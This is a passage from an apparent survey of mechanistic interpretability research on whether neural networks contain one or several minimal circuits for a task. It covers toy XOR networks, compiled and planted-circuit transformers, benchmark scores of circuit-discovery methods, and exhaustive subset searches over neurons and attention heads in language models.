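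Partial enumeration can also miss circuits. In the five-neuron XOR network, a search of the second layer with p and q fixed would find two minimal circuits, {r, s} and {t}. It would miss the full network's third circuit, {p, s, t}, which works only without q.

### Can other tests narrow the list?

If many circuits give the right answers, a stricter test might show which one best describes the network. The LessWrong series "Which Circuit is it?" tries this on MLPs trained on XOR, AND, OR and IMP ("if x1, then x2"). The networks have two hidden layers of two to four neurons, small enough to test every candidate circuit.

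The search in the series chooses which neurons to keep, then which edges to keep between them. For an XOR network, several sets of neurons were perfect, and many were not subsets of one another. Each perfect set also had several perfect versions with different edges.

Finding several perfect circuits doesn't establish that the network had several minimal ones, because perfect circuits can share a minimal circuit. In the six-component example from Hadad and colleagues, {v1, v6} and {v1, v2, v3} are both faithful and neither contains the other, but both contain {v1}, which is faithful on its own. Two perfect circuits must contain different minimal circuits only if no part of what they share is enough on its own. The series includes two perfect circuits with the same number of edges but different connections. If no perfect circuit in the network had fewer edges, both would be minimal.

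To compare the circuits, for each set of neurons the series keeps the version with the most edges, so its later tests compare circuits that probably contain unnecessary edges.

One test in the series added noise to the four inputs, and the outputs of all the circuits began to differ from the full network's. Another used inputs far outside the usual range, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1). Neither test separated the two leading sets of neurons, labeled #34 and #44.

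The result also depended on how the full network had been trained. When its training inputs had almost no noise, #44 was more robust to noise than another set, #47, but #47 did better on inputs outside the usual range. Some circuits did better than the full network. Training on just four exact inputs did little to constrain the network's behaviour on other inputs, so there was little reason to expect the circuits to agree on them.

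*Poking and Editing the Circuits*, the third post, changes the value of a neuron and checks whether the circuit predicts the effect on the full network. Changing a neuron in the circuit should affect the circuit and the full network in the same way, while changing one outside the circuit should leave the full network's output roughly the same.

| Neuron changed | Ordinary values | Extreme values |
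|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | #34 is slightly better than #44 | most circuits pass |
| Outside the circuit | both pass | all circuits fail |

Most circuits probably passed the test with extreme values inside the circuit because the neurons use tanh, an activation function that levels off for large inputs. Once a neuron has levelled off, a more extreme input barely changes its output, so the test can't distinguish between circuits.

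According to the post, the failures outside the circuit suggest that the boundary between a circuit and the rest of the network is not clean. That is a fair conclusion about the network, but a circuit can be valid even if components outside it can disrupt the task. In the five-neuron example, {p, r, s} computes XOR perfectly without q, but removing q from the full network gives the wrong answer when both inputs are on, because t then adds 2 to the output.

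However, changes inside the network can expose circuits such as {p, s, t}. When both inputs are on, t is 2 in the circuit and 0 in the full network. The circuit and the network always give the same answer, but a researcher who looked at t would see that they reach it differently.

The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, runs the network on a "clean" input and a "corrupted" one. It then copies the values of either the circuit or everything outside it from one run into the other.

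| Test | Values copied | What should happen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | the circuit's clean values into the corrupted run | the clean output returns | several circuits have perfect scores |
| Necessity | the circuit's corrupted values into the clean run | the clean output disappears | several circuits have perfect scores |
| Completeness | everything else's clean values into the corrupted run | the clean output doesn't return | #34 scores highest |
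| Independence | everything else's corrupted values into the clean run | the clean output remains | #34 scores highest |

(Completeness here is a simpler test than Wang and colleagues' criterion of the same name.)

The post concludes that #34 is the best set of neurons, but its tests couldn't show which set of edges was best. The versions of #34 with different edges all had the same scores, including pairs in which neither version contained the other.

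The completeness and independence tests may also favour larger circuits, because these leave fewer components outside the circuit to restore or disrupt the output. The full network would pass both tests trivially, because nothing is outside it. Minimality favours smaller circuits, but if a network has two separate minimal circuits, each could fail the completeness test because the other is outside it.

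These tests help researchers choose an explanation, but they reduce the number of valid circuits only if researchers include them in the definition of a valid circuit. If a valid circuit also had to score at least as well as #34 on completeness and independence, #34 would be the only set of neurons left in this network, with several possible sets of edges. How often this would happen in other networks is unknown, because the posts follow only a few examples in detail.

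### From logic gates to language models

The Boolean experiments show that training can produce a network with many perfect circuits, even for a function as simple as XOR. But we can't use them to predict how many a language model has, because some differences between the two kinds of network would raise the number and others would lower it.

The number of explanations rose steeply as the MLPs became wider but fell as they learned more gates. Language models have thousands of components and use the same ones for a huge range of tasks, so the two effects would push the number in opposite directions. Experiments on networks with at most five neurons per layer and four gates can't show which effect would be stronger.

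The tests also differ. An XOR circuit has to give the right bit on only four inputs, which is fairly easy. A circuit for IOI has to work for many names and sentences, which should rule out some circuits that happen to work on a few inputs. But tests on language models usually allow some error on average, so they accept circuits that a test for zero error would reject.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports some direct evidence that non-uniqueness isn't limited to toy networks. Its findings in Pythia, a family of open language models, suggest that the problem persists in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The paper distinguishes having several circuits in one unchanged network from compensation, as with Wang and colleagues' backup heads, and from the fact that networks with different weights can perform equally well. Compensation can still make it harder to tell how many circuits a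 network has.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* gives a theoretical reason to expect several circuits in large models. It proves that a network has several faithful circuits with little overlap if it behaves roughly linearly near the inputs of interest and the right answer leads by a clear margin. When the network is roughly linear, its score for an answer is approximately a sum of contributions from individual edges, and different sets of edges can have nearly the same sum. Because the right answer leads by a clear margin, a small difference in the sum won't change the prediction.

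This doesn't prove that there are several minimal circuits, since two circuits with little overlap could still share a small faithful core. It also depends on assuming linearity, which may fail when researchers remove most of a network. The answer may also depend on the choice of components. Some researchers build circuits from learned features, which are patterns of activity that are easier to interpret than single neurons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open whether these circuits are closer to unique.

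## Can a network built around a known circuit supply the missing answer?

When a method finds a circuit in a language model, researchers have no known correct circuit to compare it with. If they build a network themselves, they know at least one of its circuits before the search begins and can check the method's result against it.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. Some operations act on each position in the text separately, as an MLP block does. Others select positions and average a value over them, as an attention head does.

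Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the program, with one node for each operation.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP block or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. Arrange the parts in layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own place in the running total that passes between layers.
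6. Fill in the weights.

One of Lindner and colleagues' examples is the program that Miller and colleagues used to compare ablations, which computes the share of x's so far. On the text "xacx", it works like this:

| Step of the program | Component | Result at the four positions |
|---|---|---|
| Is this character an x? | MLP block in layer 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Look at this position and all earlier ones | attention head in layer 2 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 positions |
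| Average the first result over those positions | the same head | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

The compiled transformer stores 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, one records whether the character is an x, and one holds the answer. Each of the two layers has an attention block followed by an MLP block, so the first attention block and the last MLP block are unused.

With only four blocks, the circuits are easy to count. Only the first MLP block can identify the x's, and only the second attention block can write the answer, so every faithful circuit contains both. These two blocks are also enough on their own. Four of the 16 subsets are therefore faithful, and only one of those is minimal.

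Other compiled programs could have several minimal circuits. If a program identified the x's twice and accepted either result, the compiled network could have two interchangeable blocks and a different minimal circuit containing each one.

Compiled networks also differ from trained ones because most of their weights are zero and each variable is stored separately. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compressed version. The network above worked as well with six numbers per position as with 14. But when they compressed a network that sorts numbers, the compressed version encoded each item's target position differently from the original, while still sorting almost perfectly. Training can therefore change how a network works without changing its answers, so the original program may no longer be a reliable description of the network's workings.

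### Training a transformer to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, address this by training the inside of the network as well as its answers. They built 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. They assigned each component of the original circuit to a component of the new transformer and left other components spare. Training then rewarded the transformer for meeting three conditions:

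- It gives the right answer.
- If an assigned component takes its value from another input, the output changes as it would in the original program.
- If a spare component takes its value from another input, the output stays the same.

When the x-counting program runs on "xacx", its output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. If the component that identifies x's takes its value from the other input, "aaxa", that value is 0, 0, 1, 0, and the output should change to 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. If a spare head takes its value from "aaxa" instead, the output should stay the same.

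Without the third condition, which was new, the assigned components behaved correctly but spare components also affected the output. Adding it left the spare components with almost no individual effect. The resulting transformers also had weights much more like those of ordinary trained networks than compiled transformers do.

### How well do discovery methods recover the planted circuit?

Researchers usually score a method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random edge from the planted circuit above a random edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

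ACDC did best overall on Gupta and colleagues' 16 main models, although it was not significantly different from EAP-IG. A randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen EAP score about 91% of the time. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers built the models. EAP relies on gradients, and they found that the gradients were very small, possibly because of the strict training.

*MIB* tests circuit-finding methods on ordinary language models and on a network with a planted circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Because the planted circuit is known, the circuits found in that network can be scored against it using AUROC. The correct circuits in the ordinary models are unknown, so the table instead gives the average distance between the behaviour of the circuits found and that of the full model.

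| Method | AUROC on the planted circuit (1 is best) | Distance from GPT-2 small on IOI (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Measured effect of replacing each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, two versions | 0.71 and 0.81 | 0.03 and 0.03 |
| Learned masks | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

A method can score very differently in the two columns. Measuring each edge's effect directly gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than guessing on the planted circuit. Information flow routes, which selects edges with similar values at their two ends and ablates nothing, did about as well as EAP on the planted circuit and much worse in GPT-2 small.

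The 0.28 may mean that the method found a different faithful circuit, but the table can't show this because its two columns describe different networks. The benchmark's researchers offer two other explanations: they used fewer prompts for this method because it is slow, and the method ignores how edges affect one another.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well.

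The highest scores come from an extension of Gupta and colleagues' collection. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a neural network on the answer keys of some models and used it to predict circuits in others. The network's median AUROC on 16 new cases was 0.946. A second method, fitted to each model separately without its answer key, reached 0.950.

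Even methods with these scores can make many errors. In a network with 10 circuit edges and 190 others, an AUROC of 0.946 would mean each circuit edge ranks below about ten of the others on average. The first method also learns from the answer keys which circuit to prefer. If a network had two circuits, the method could learn to pick the one that researchers usually plant, and its high score would provide no information about the other.

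Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks with known circuits. For real transformers, they know of no established way to obtain a circuit that is provably correct or unique. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instead uses the planted circuits to test whether AI agents that know where a circuit is can explain what each of its components does.

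### Is the planted circuit the only one?

A network can meet all three of Gupta and colleagues' training conditions and still have circuits besides the planted one. Suppose a task has a yes-or-no answer, and the planted component *p* and three spare components, u1, u2 and u3, each carry the right answer. The output copies *p* unless exactly two of the spares differ from *p*, in which case it is the opposite of *p*.

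- In the full network, all four agree, so the output is right.
- If *p* takes its value from an input with the other answer, all three spares disagree with it. The output follows *p*, as the program requires.
- If one spare takes its value from such an input, only that one disagrees with *p*, so the output stays the same.

If we now keep only u1 and u2 and replace the values of *p* and u3 with the wrong answer, exactly two spares disagree with *p*, so the network outputs the opposite of *p*, which is the right answer. The network therefore has four minimal circuits: {p}, {u1,u2}, {u1,u3} and {u2,u3}.

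Suppose a method ranks u1 and u2 first, *p* third and u3 last. Its top two components form a perfect circuit, but *p* outranks only one of the three spares, so the AUROC for components is 1/3, worse than guessing.

Gupta and colleagues later made the third condition stricter to stop spare components from acting as backups for one another. When training the 69 models they added after their main experiments, they replaced the values of a random set of spare components at once, choosing each with probability one half. The stricter condition would also rule out the example above, because replacing two spares there changes the output.

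Replacing any one planted component's value with its value on another input changed at least some outputs in 15 of the 16 main models and in the IOI model. (The exception copies its input, and at least one of its planted components had no measurable effect.) If the faithfulness test were monotone and allowed no errors, every faithful circuit in those models would have to contain all the planted components. The planted circuit would then be the only minimal one, provided that it was faithful itself.

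Many of the planted circuits aren't faithful on their own, at least with mean or zero ablation. The table shows how often some of them gave the right answer when Gupta and colleagues ablated everything else.

| Task | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of x's so far | 0% | 13% |
| Share of opening minus share of closing brackets | 53% | 25% |
| Copy the input | 63% | 63% |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 83% | 53% |
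| Detect spam keywords | 100% | 99.5% |
| Classify emojis by sentiment | 100% | 100% |

Only seven of the 16 planted circuits scored above 90% with mean ablation. The x-counting circuit scored 0%, partly because an answer must be within 0.05 of the original to count. It scored 84% when the margin was 0.25, but that is a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1.

In the x-counting model, ablating any one spare component by replacing it with its average changed at most 9% of the outputs, but ablating them all changed every output. The spares may back one another up. A faithful circuit would then need some of them, and there might be several ways to choose which. Small errors from the individual ablations could also have added up. Gupta and colleagues warn that ablating many components at once can push a network into states it never normally reaches.

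The answer key also identifies only whole attention heads. A head can contribute through where it attends, what it copies, or both, and training didn't control which. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted a whole head as found if a method selected any part of it. A network with a single circuit of heads could still have several circuits of smaller parts.

They didn't search for alternative circuits, but a complete search would be feasible in the smallest models. A transformer with two layers, each with four heads and an MLP block, has 10 components and only 1,024 subsets. The IOI model has 24 heads and six MLP blocks, so it has about a billion subsets.

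Both compiled programs in Shi and colleagues' study passed the independence test, which is weak evidence against a second, separate circuit. The test doesn't check for alternative circuits that share components with the first.

Even a complete search of planted networks might reveal little about language models, because the training used to plant a circuit removes much of the redundancy that could produce several circuits. In the planted IOI model, replacing the value of a planted component changed between 48% and 100% of outputs. In GPT-2 small, replacing a head in the published IOI circuit changed only 2.8% of outputs on average, and some heads outside the circuit mattered more than some inside it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the real circuit may be more spread out or redundant.

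*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) plants a circuit in a real model without assuming it is unique. Fine-tuning adds small trainable units to the model. Examples of one chosen behaviour update only a designated set of these units, while all other examples update every unit. A circuit-finding method does well if it finds a verified circuit inside the designated set, whichever of those units the circuit uses.

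The researchers ablate the designated set to check that the behaviour depends on it. With a monotone test, this would show that every circuit needs at least one unit from the set, but some circuits might also use units outside it. The test may not be monotone, since the paper points out that the whole set can fail even when smaller subsets work.

### Networks with very few weights

Another strategy is to let the circuit form during training but make it easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

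They then used learned masks to find a small circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a single neuron or channel and an edge is a single weight. An early MLP block detects quotation marks and tells single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Nine edges have only 512 subsets, so researchers could check them all to see whether the edges form a minimal circuit. This wouldn't show whether other circuits exist elsewhere in the model.

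For a model of a given size, having fewer non-zero weights makes predictions worse. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They also trained sparse models to mirror existing dense ones, and changes to a component of the sparse model had the expected effects in the dense model. But the two models could have different numbers of circuits, because the dense model may have redundancy that the sparse one lacks.

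*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. These explanations help researchers understand a circuit they already have, but a weight can have a clear role in several circuits.

Gao and colleagues mainly checked that each circuit is enough for its task and that removing it from the full model severely harms performance. The second check is evidence against an alternative circuit that shares no parts with it, but it doesn't show that the circuit is unique. In the earlier example where A needs either B1 or B2, removing {A, B1} breaks the network, but {A, B2} is another minimal circuit.

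Some redundancy also remains in the sparse models. The masks often left nodes that had almost no effect, and the researchers removed these by hand. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, they also merged a few nodes that seemed to do the same job, deleting some and strengthening others to compensate. The result is easier to read, but it is no longer a subset of the original network's components, so it wouldn't count as a circuit of that network under the definition used here.

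## How far can enumeration go inside a pretrained language model?

Pretrained language models have too many components for researchers to test every subset, but they can shortlist a dozen or so and test every subset of those. Twelve components have 4,096 subsets, and 14 have 16,384. Researchers usually leave everything outside the shortlist intact, so the search covers every combination of shortlisted components but doesn't directly test the rest of the model.

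### From Scar to Simba

An essay by Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a riddle about *The Lion King* that the model Qwen3-32B answers with "Scar". When Goodfire's researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead. This shows that the group matters, but removing only four of the neurons might have been enough to change the answer, or removing four different ones might have worked as well.

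Yavuz investigated this possibility in a single-author preprint, using three smaller models and 20 two-step questions. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba as the main character and then Scar as his father's killer. The models recalled nearly all the individual facts but combined them correctly only about half the time, which left 10 or 11 usable questions per model.

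For each question, Yavuz overwrote some neurons with the values they take when the model answers only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer flips if the model's score for "Simba" then exceeds its score for "Scar". Yavuz chose the 12 neurons as follows:

1. Use gradients to estimate the effect of overwriting each neuron in the relevant layers.
2. Overwrite each of the top 300 neurons on its own and measure the actual effect.
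3. Take the six with the largest measured effects, then the next six by estimated effect.

The last six give neurons that do little on their own a chance to be included.

Overwriting all 12 neurons flipped 28 of the 32 answers, while overwriting 12 random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question.

| Model | Answers flipped by all 12 | Size of the smallest flipping subset, by question | Flipped answers with two non-overlapping flipping subsets |
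|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 7 of 8 |

No question needed all 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subsets had four, eight and seven neurons in the three models. The last column depends on small details of the definition. For example, an earlier version of the analysis counted exact ties as flips and gave 4 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B.

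Non-overlapping flipping subsets were more common when the model was less confident, as measured by the margin between its score for the right answer and its score for the alternative. Of the 15 questions where this margin was below 4, 13 had them, compared with 4 of the 13 questions with larger margins. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and the questions differ in other ways.

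The same pattern could arise if the neurons' effects simply add up. Suppose overwriting each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 4.5, overwriting any five neurons flips the answer, and the shortlist can supply two separate groups of five. If the margin is 7.5, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight share at least four. There are 495 groups of eight, so a question can have hundreds of minimal subsets even when every two of them overlap.

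The real effects were roughly additive. The sum of the neurons' individual effects, with one scaling factor per question, typically explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets. Only 22 of the 2,112 pairs of neurons had a joint effect that clearly differed from the sum of their separate effects.

### Neurons that matter but carry no information

In another experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B about capital cities, with two options for each question. He chose 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero, and the resulting group passed the usual checks:

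- Zeroing the group reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.
- The individual effects added up almost perfectly.
- The subsets that mattered most for one wording of a question also mattered most for others.
- The same neurons reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital-city questions, the margin barely changed. The values were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing the neurons therefore seems to remove a constant that the model relies on. Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information specific to Paris or Stockholm.

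Yavuz found between 15 and 306 minimal sets for these questions. Eight of the ten questions had two minimal sets with no neurons in common. All of those sets depend on zero ablation. Replacing the whole group's values with values from other questions instead has almost no effect, so there is nothing meaningful to count. Testing every subset removes search errors but can't correct for an unsuitable ablation.

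The problem also occurs with larger components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that ablating one task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks damages an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit, because the circuits consist largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but only a small part of each example's circuit consisted of neurons that recurred across examples.

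The neurons in the two-step experiment were more specific than those in the capital-city experiment. They had little effect on other two-step questions when Yavuz overwrote them in the same way. But overwriting them with values from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the margin in a typical case, so part of the shift from Scar to Simba may come from disrupting the right answer, whatever the new values contain.

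### The smallest set of heads

The preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) exhaustively tests attention heads on IOI in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random training seed.

Each test uses two prompts that differ only in which name occurs twice. For example, the base prompt might end "John gave a drink to" (answer "Mary") and the donor prompt "Mary gave a drink to" (answer "John"). The researchers run the model on the base prompt, but at the last word they replace the outputs of a set of heads with those heads' outputs on the donor prompt. The test succeeds if the model now assigns a higher probability to the donor prompt's answer than to the base prompt's.

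Write μ_S for the success rate of a set of heads *S*. The circuit size at a threshold τ is the number of heads in the smallest set that exceeds it:

$$M_\tau = \min\{\,|S| : \mu_S > \tau\,\}$$

For each model, He and colleagues shortlisted the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts, or 33.6 million tests. They also tested each of the model's 144 heads alone and all 10,296 pairs, to check whether the shortlist had missed a smaller set.

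| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three in the shortlist | Size at 90% | Size at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

At the 90% threshold, no pair of heads is enough in GPT-2 small, and exactly one pair is enough in each of the other five models. The sizes at 90% are therefore exact over all 144 heads, at least for these prompts. GPT-2 small's size of four at 95% is exact only within the shortlist.

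These results don't give the number of minimal sets. A model with exactly one successful pair could also have minimal sets of three or more heads, as long as they don't contain that pair. In GPT-2 small, only one set of three from the shortlist succeeds, but the shortlist covers just 364 of the 487,344 possible sets of three. Checking every set of three would take about a billion tests, roughly 30 times as many as the shortlist needed.

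Circuit size can also change while the model's behaviour stays almost the same. In the second half of training, the seed 21 model's accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%, but the best pair's success rate fell from 95.8% to about 94% and then rose to 96.3%. The circuit size at the 95% threshold therefore went from two to three and back to two.

He and colleagues found similar variation in 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Each network had six hidden units and learned to tell with perfect accuracy whether it had read an odd or even number of 1s. Six units have only 64 subsets, so the researchers could test them all. The smallest subset that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in 19 and four in one.

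### How many tests does a claim about size need?

The success rates in the table are exact for 2,048 pairs of prompts, but researchers usually want to make claims about all prompts of a given type. He and colleagues worked out how many tests such a claim needs. Suppose the claim is that some set of at most *k* heads succeeds more often than τ, and the best such set exceeds τ by a small gap Δ. If the chance of wrongly accepting a false claim must be at most α, the average number of tests is at least about

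$$\frac{2\,\tau(1-\tau)\,\ln(1/\alpha)}{\Delta^2}$$

With a threshold of 90% and a 5% chance of error, the number of tests is about 1,350 for a gap of two percentage points and 5,400 for a gap of one. Halving the gap quadruples that number because the random error in a measured success rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests.

The procedure from He and colleagues needed 3.5 to 19 times this minimum. Showing that two heads are enough typically took 391 tests in the seed 81 model, whose best pair is well above the 90% threshold. Showing that three are enough in GPT-2 small took about 94,000 tests, because its best set is only half a percentage point above the threshold.

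A common shortcut is to score every candidate on one batch of prompts and report any that pass. With hundreds of candidates, at least one is likely to score too high by chance. When the best candidate's true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, this shortcut wrongly reported a pass 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

Showing that no smaller set works is much harder, because every smaller set needs its own tests. Each bad set is easy to rule out, since a set that succeeded at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time. He et al. ran these tests on seven larger models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Ruling out every pair of heads took between 110,000 and 330,000 tests per case, even though most sets needed only two tests.

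They established the exact circuit size at 90% in six of 16 combinations of model and task. Recalling a country's capital takes exactly three heads in the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, but two in the model with 1.5 billion. For IOI in the largest model, they could show only that the size is between two and seven. That model's 784 heads form about 3 × 10¹⁴ sets of six, too many to rule out by testing each one.

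### Changing an answer and doing the task alone

The sets that Yavuz and He and colleagues found change the model's answer while the rest of the model keeps running, but a circuit, as defined here, has to do the task with everything else ablated. The three heads that transfer the answer in GPT-2 small probably wouldn't pass that test. Wang and colleagues found that these heads steer later heads away from the repeated name, and those later heads copy the right name to the output. The later heads aren't in the set, so the test would ablate them, but when the answer is transferred they still run and respond to the changed signal.

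*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tests both properties in a six-layer, 192-head section of Gemma 4 31B. On three of four tasks, removing four particular heads raised the error rate from 22–27% to 43–47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But keeping only those four heads gave an error rate of 50%, no better than keeping four random ones.

*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) argues that isolating a set of heads is the wrong test. In its 1,600-head model, removing forty heads flips a decision, and copying in forty heads recovers 86% of it. Keeping only forty heads requires replacing the other 1,560 or so with their averages, which also removes general processing that the forty rely on. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to find the heads specific to one decision. To count circuits, though, researchers have to either include the general processing in the circuit or explicitly leave it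 intact.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* leaves most of the model intact while testing small sets of neurons. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B should predict a word that starts with a vowel after the word "an". Of the 86,016 neurons in six MLP blocks, the researchers kept six, plus four that matter on many kinds of prompt, and removed the rest. The model's predictions barely changed, with a median KL divergence of 0.053, compared with 4.99 when the researchers removed only the six. These neurons are therefore enough within their own layers when the attention heads and the other MLP blocks are still running. Removing any one of them does little damage, but removing several does much more, so they may contain several minimal sets.

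*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) searched for the smallest set of components that reproduces a single prediction. In models with up to seven billion parameters, it found sets of two to 21 components, out of tens of thousands. No random set of the same size reproduced a prediction. But the search didn't finish for every prediction, and a set that works on one prompt may not work for the task as a whole.

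The distinction also changes what Yavuz's non-overlapping subsets mean. Suppose the task is to answer "Scar", and ablating a neuron means replacing its value with the one it has on the first-step question. A flipping subset is then a set of neurons whose ablation stops the model from answering "Scar". If the test is monotone, this is a blocking set, so every faithful circuit must contain at least one of its neurons. Any faithful circuit therefore needs neurons from both of two non-overlapping flipping subsets, so the two subsets aren't alternative circuits.

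In the example where each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1, the two counts even move in opposite directions. Here a circuit is a set of shortlisted neurons that preserves the answer when the researcher overwrites the rest of the shortlist.

| | Margin of 4.5 | Margin of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons needed to flip the answer | 5 | 8 |
| Minimal flipping subsets | 792 | 495 |
| Can two of them be separate? | yes | no |
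| Neurons needed to preserve the answer | 8 | 5 |
| Minimal circuits | 495 | 792 |
| Can two of them be separate? | no | yes |

The less confident model has separate flipping subsets but no separate circuits, and the reverse is true of the more confident one. So the link with confidence that Yavuz found isn't evidence that less confident models have more alternative circuits. His data could be used to check whether they do, because he measured the effect of overwriting every subset of the 12 neurons, and keeping a subset is the same as overwriting the others.

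### What a shortlist leaves out

Yavuz notes that his shortlists favour neurons that matter individually and may miss those that matter only in combination. A shortlist based on removing heads one at a time can likewise leave out both heads in an interchangeable pair.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares two ways of overwriting a model's internal values. Noising copies values from a corrupted prompt into a run on the normal prompt, while denoising copies normal values into a corrupted run. Denoising can reveal components that noising misses. When either of two components is enough to produce the answer (an OR gate), noising one of them changes nothing, but denoising either one restores the answer. When the task needs both (an AND gate), noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

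*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes circuits as combinations of AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, which add up contributions. The smallest fully faithful circuit contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge from each OR gate. Any of that gate's edges will do, so OR gates can give rise to several smallest circuits. The paper also proves that noising can't recover complete OR gates, so a shortlist based on noising alone could leave out the components that make the count larger than one.

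Researchers could build one shortlist from each kind of test and combine them, although every extra component doubles the number of subsets. They can also check a shortlist against the rest of the model, as He and colleagues did by testing every pair of heads. The shortlist contained the best pair in all six models, but this doesn't rule out larger sets whose heads have little effect individually.

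### At least two circuits, or exactly two

A researcher can show that a model has at least two minimal circuits by finding two faithful circuits with no components in common, provided the model fails when every component is ablated. Each faithful circuit contains a minimal one, and these two minimal circuits must be different because they share no components. The researcher doesn't need to find the minimal circuits or assume that the test is monotone. If the two faithful circuits overlap, the researcher also has to show that no subset of the shared components is faithful on its own.

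To show that there are exactly two minimal circuits, a researcher has to rule out any others. This can be quick if the test is monotone. Suppose the two known circuits are {a, b} and {c, d}. A third minimal circuit can't contain either of them, so it must lack a or b, and also c or d. The researcher can test the full model with one head removed from each pair, which gives four cases. If the model fails in all four, there is no third minimal circuit, even among 144 heads.

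Without monotonicity, those four failures rule out only the four sets tested, and another set could still be faithful. Given Shi and colleagues' results for IOI, researchers can't assume the quick method works for language models.

A complete search of a shortlist can give an exact count of the circuits within it, but only for when the rest of the model is intact. If the test is monotone, that count is also a lower bound for the whole model, for the same reason as in the search of an image classifier's last layers. Finding two minimal circuits in the shortlist would then prove that the model has at least two, while finding only one would not rule out others. If the test is not monotone, the model may have fewer minimal circuits than the search found.

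## Can repeated search find different circuits without listing them all?

Two faithful circuits are enough to prove that a model has more than one minimal circuit, provided their shared part contains no faithful circuit. Running the same search method twice tends to return many of the same edges. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (ICML 2026), Chen, Jin, Niu and colleagues therefore penalise each new search for reusing edges from an earlier result. They call this method Overlap-Aware Sheaf Repulsion (OASR), where a sheaf is a circuit that can do the task with everything else set to zero. They use it to challenge the assumption that a model does each task with a single mechanism, or nearly so.

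### A surcharge on used edges

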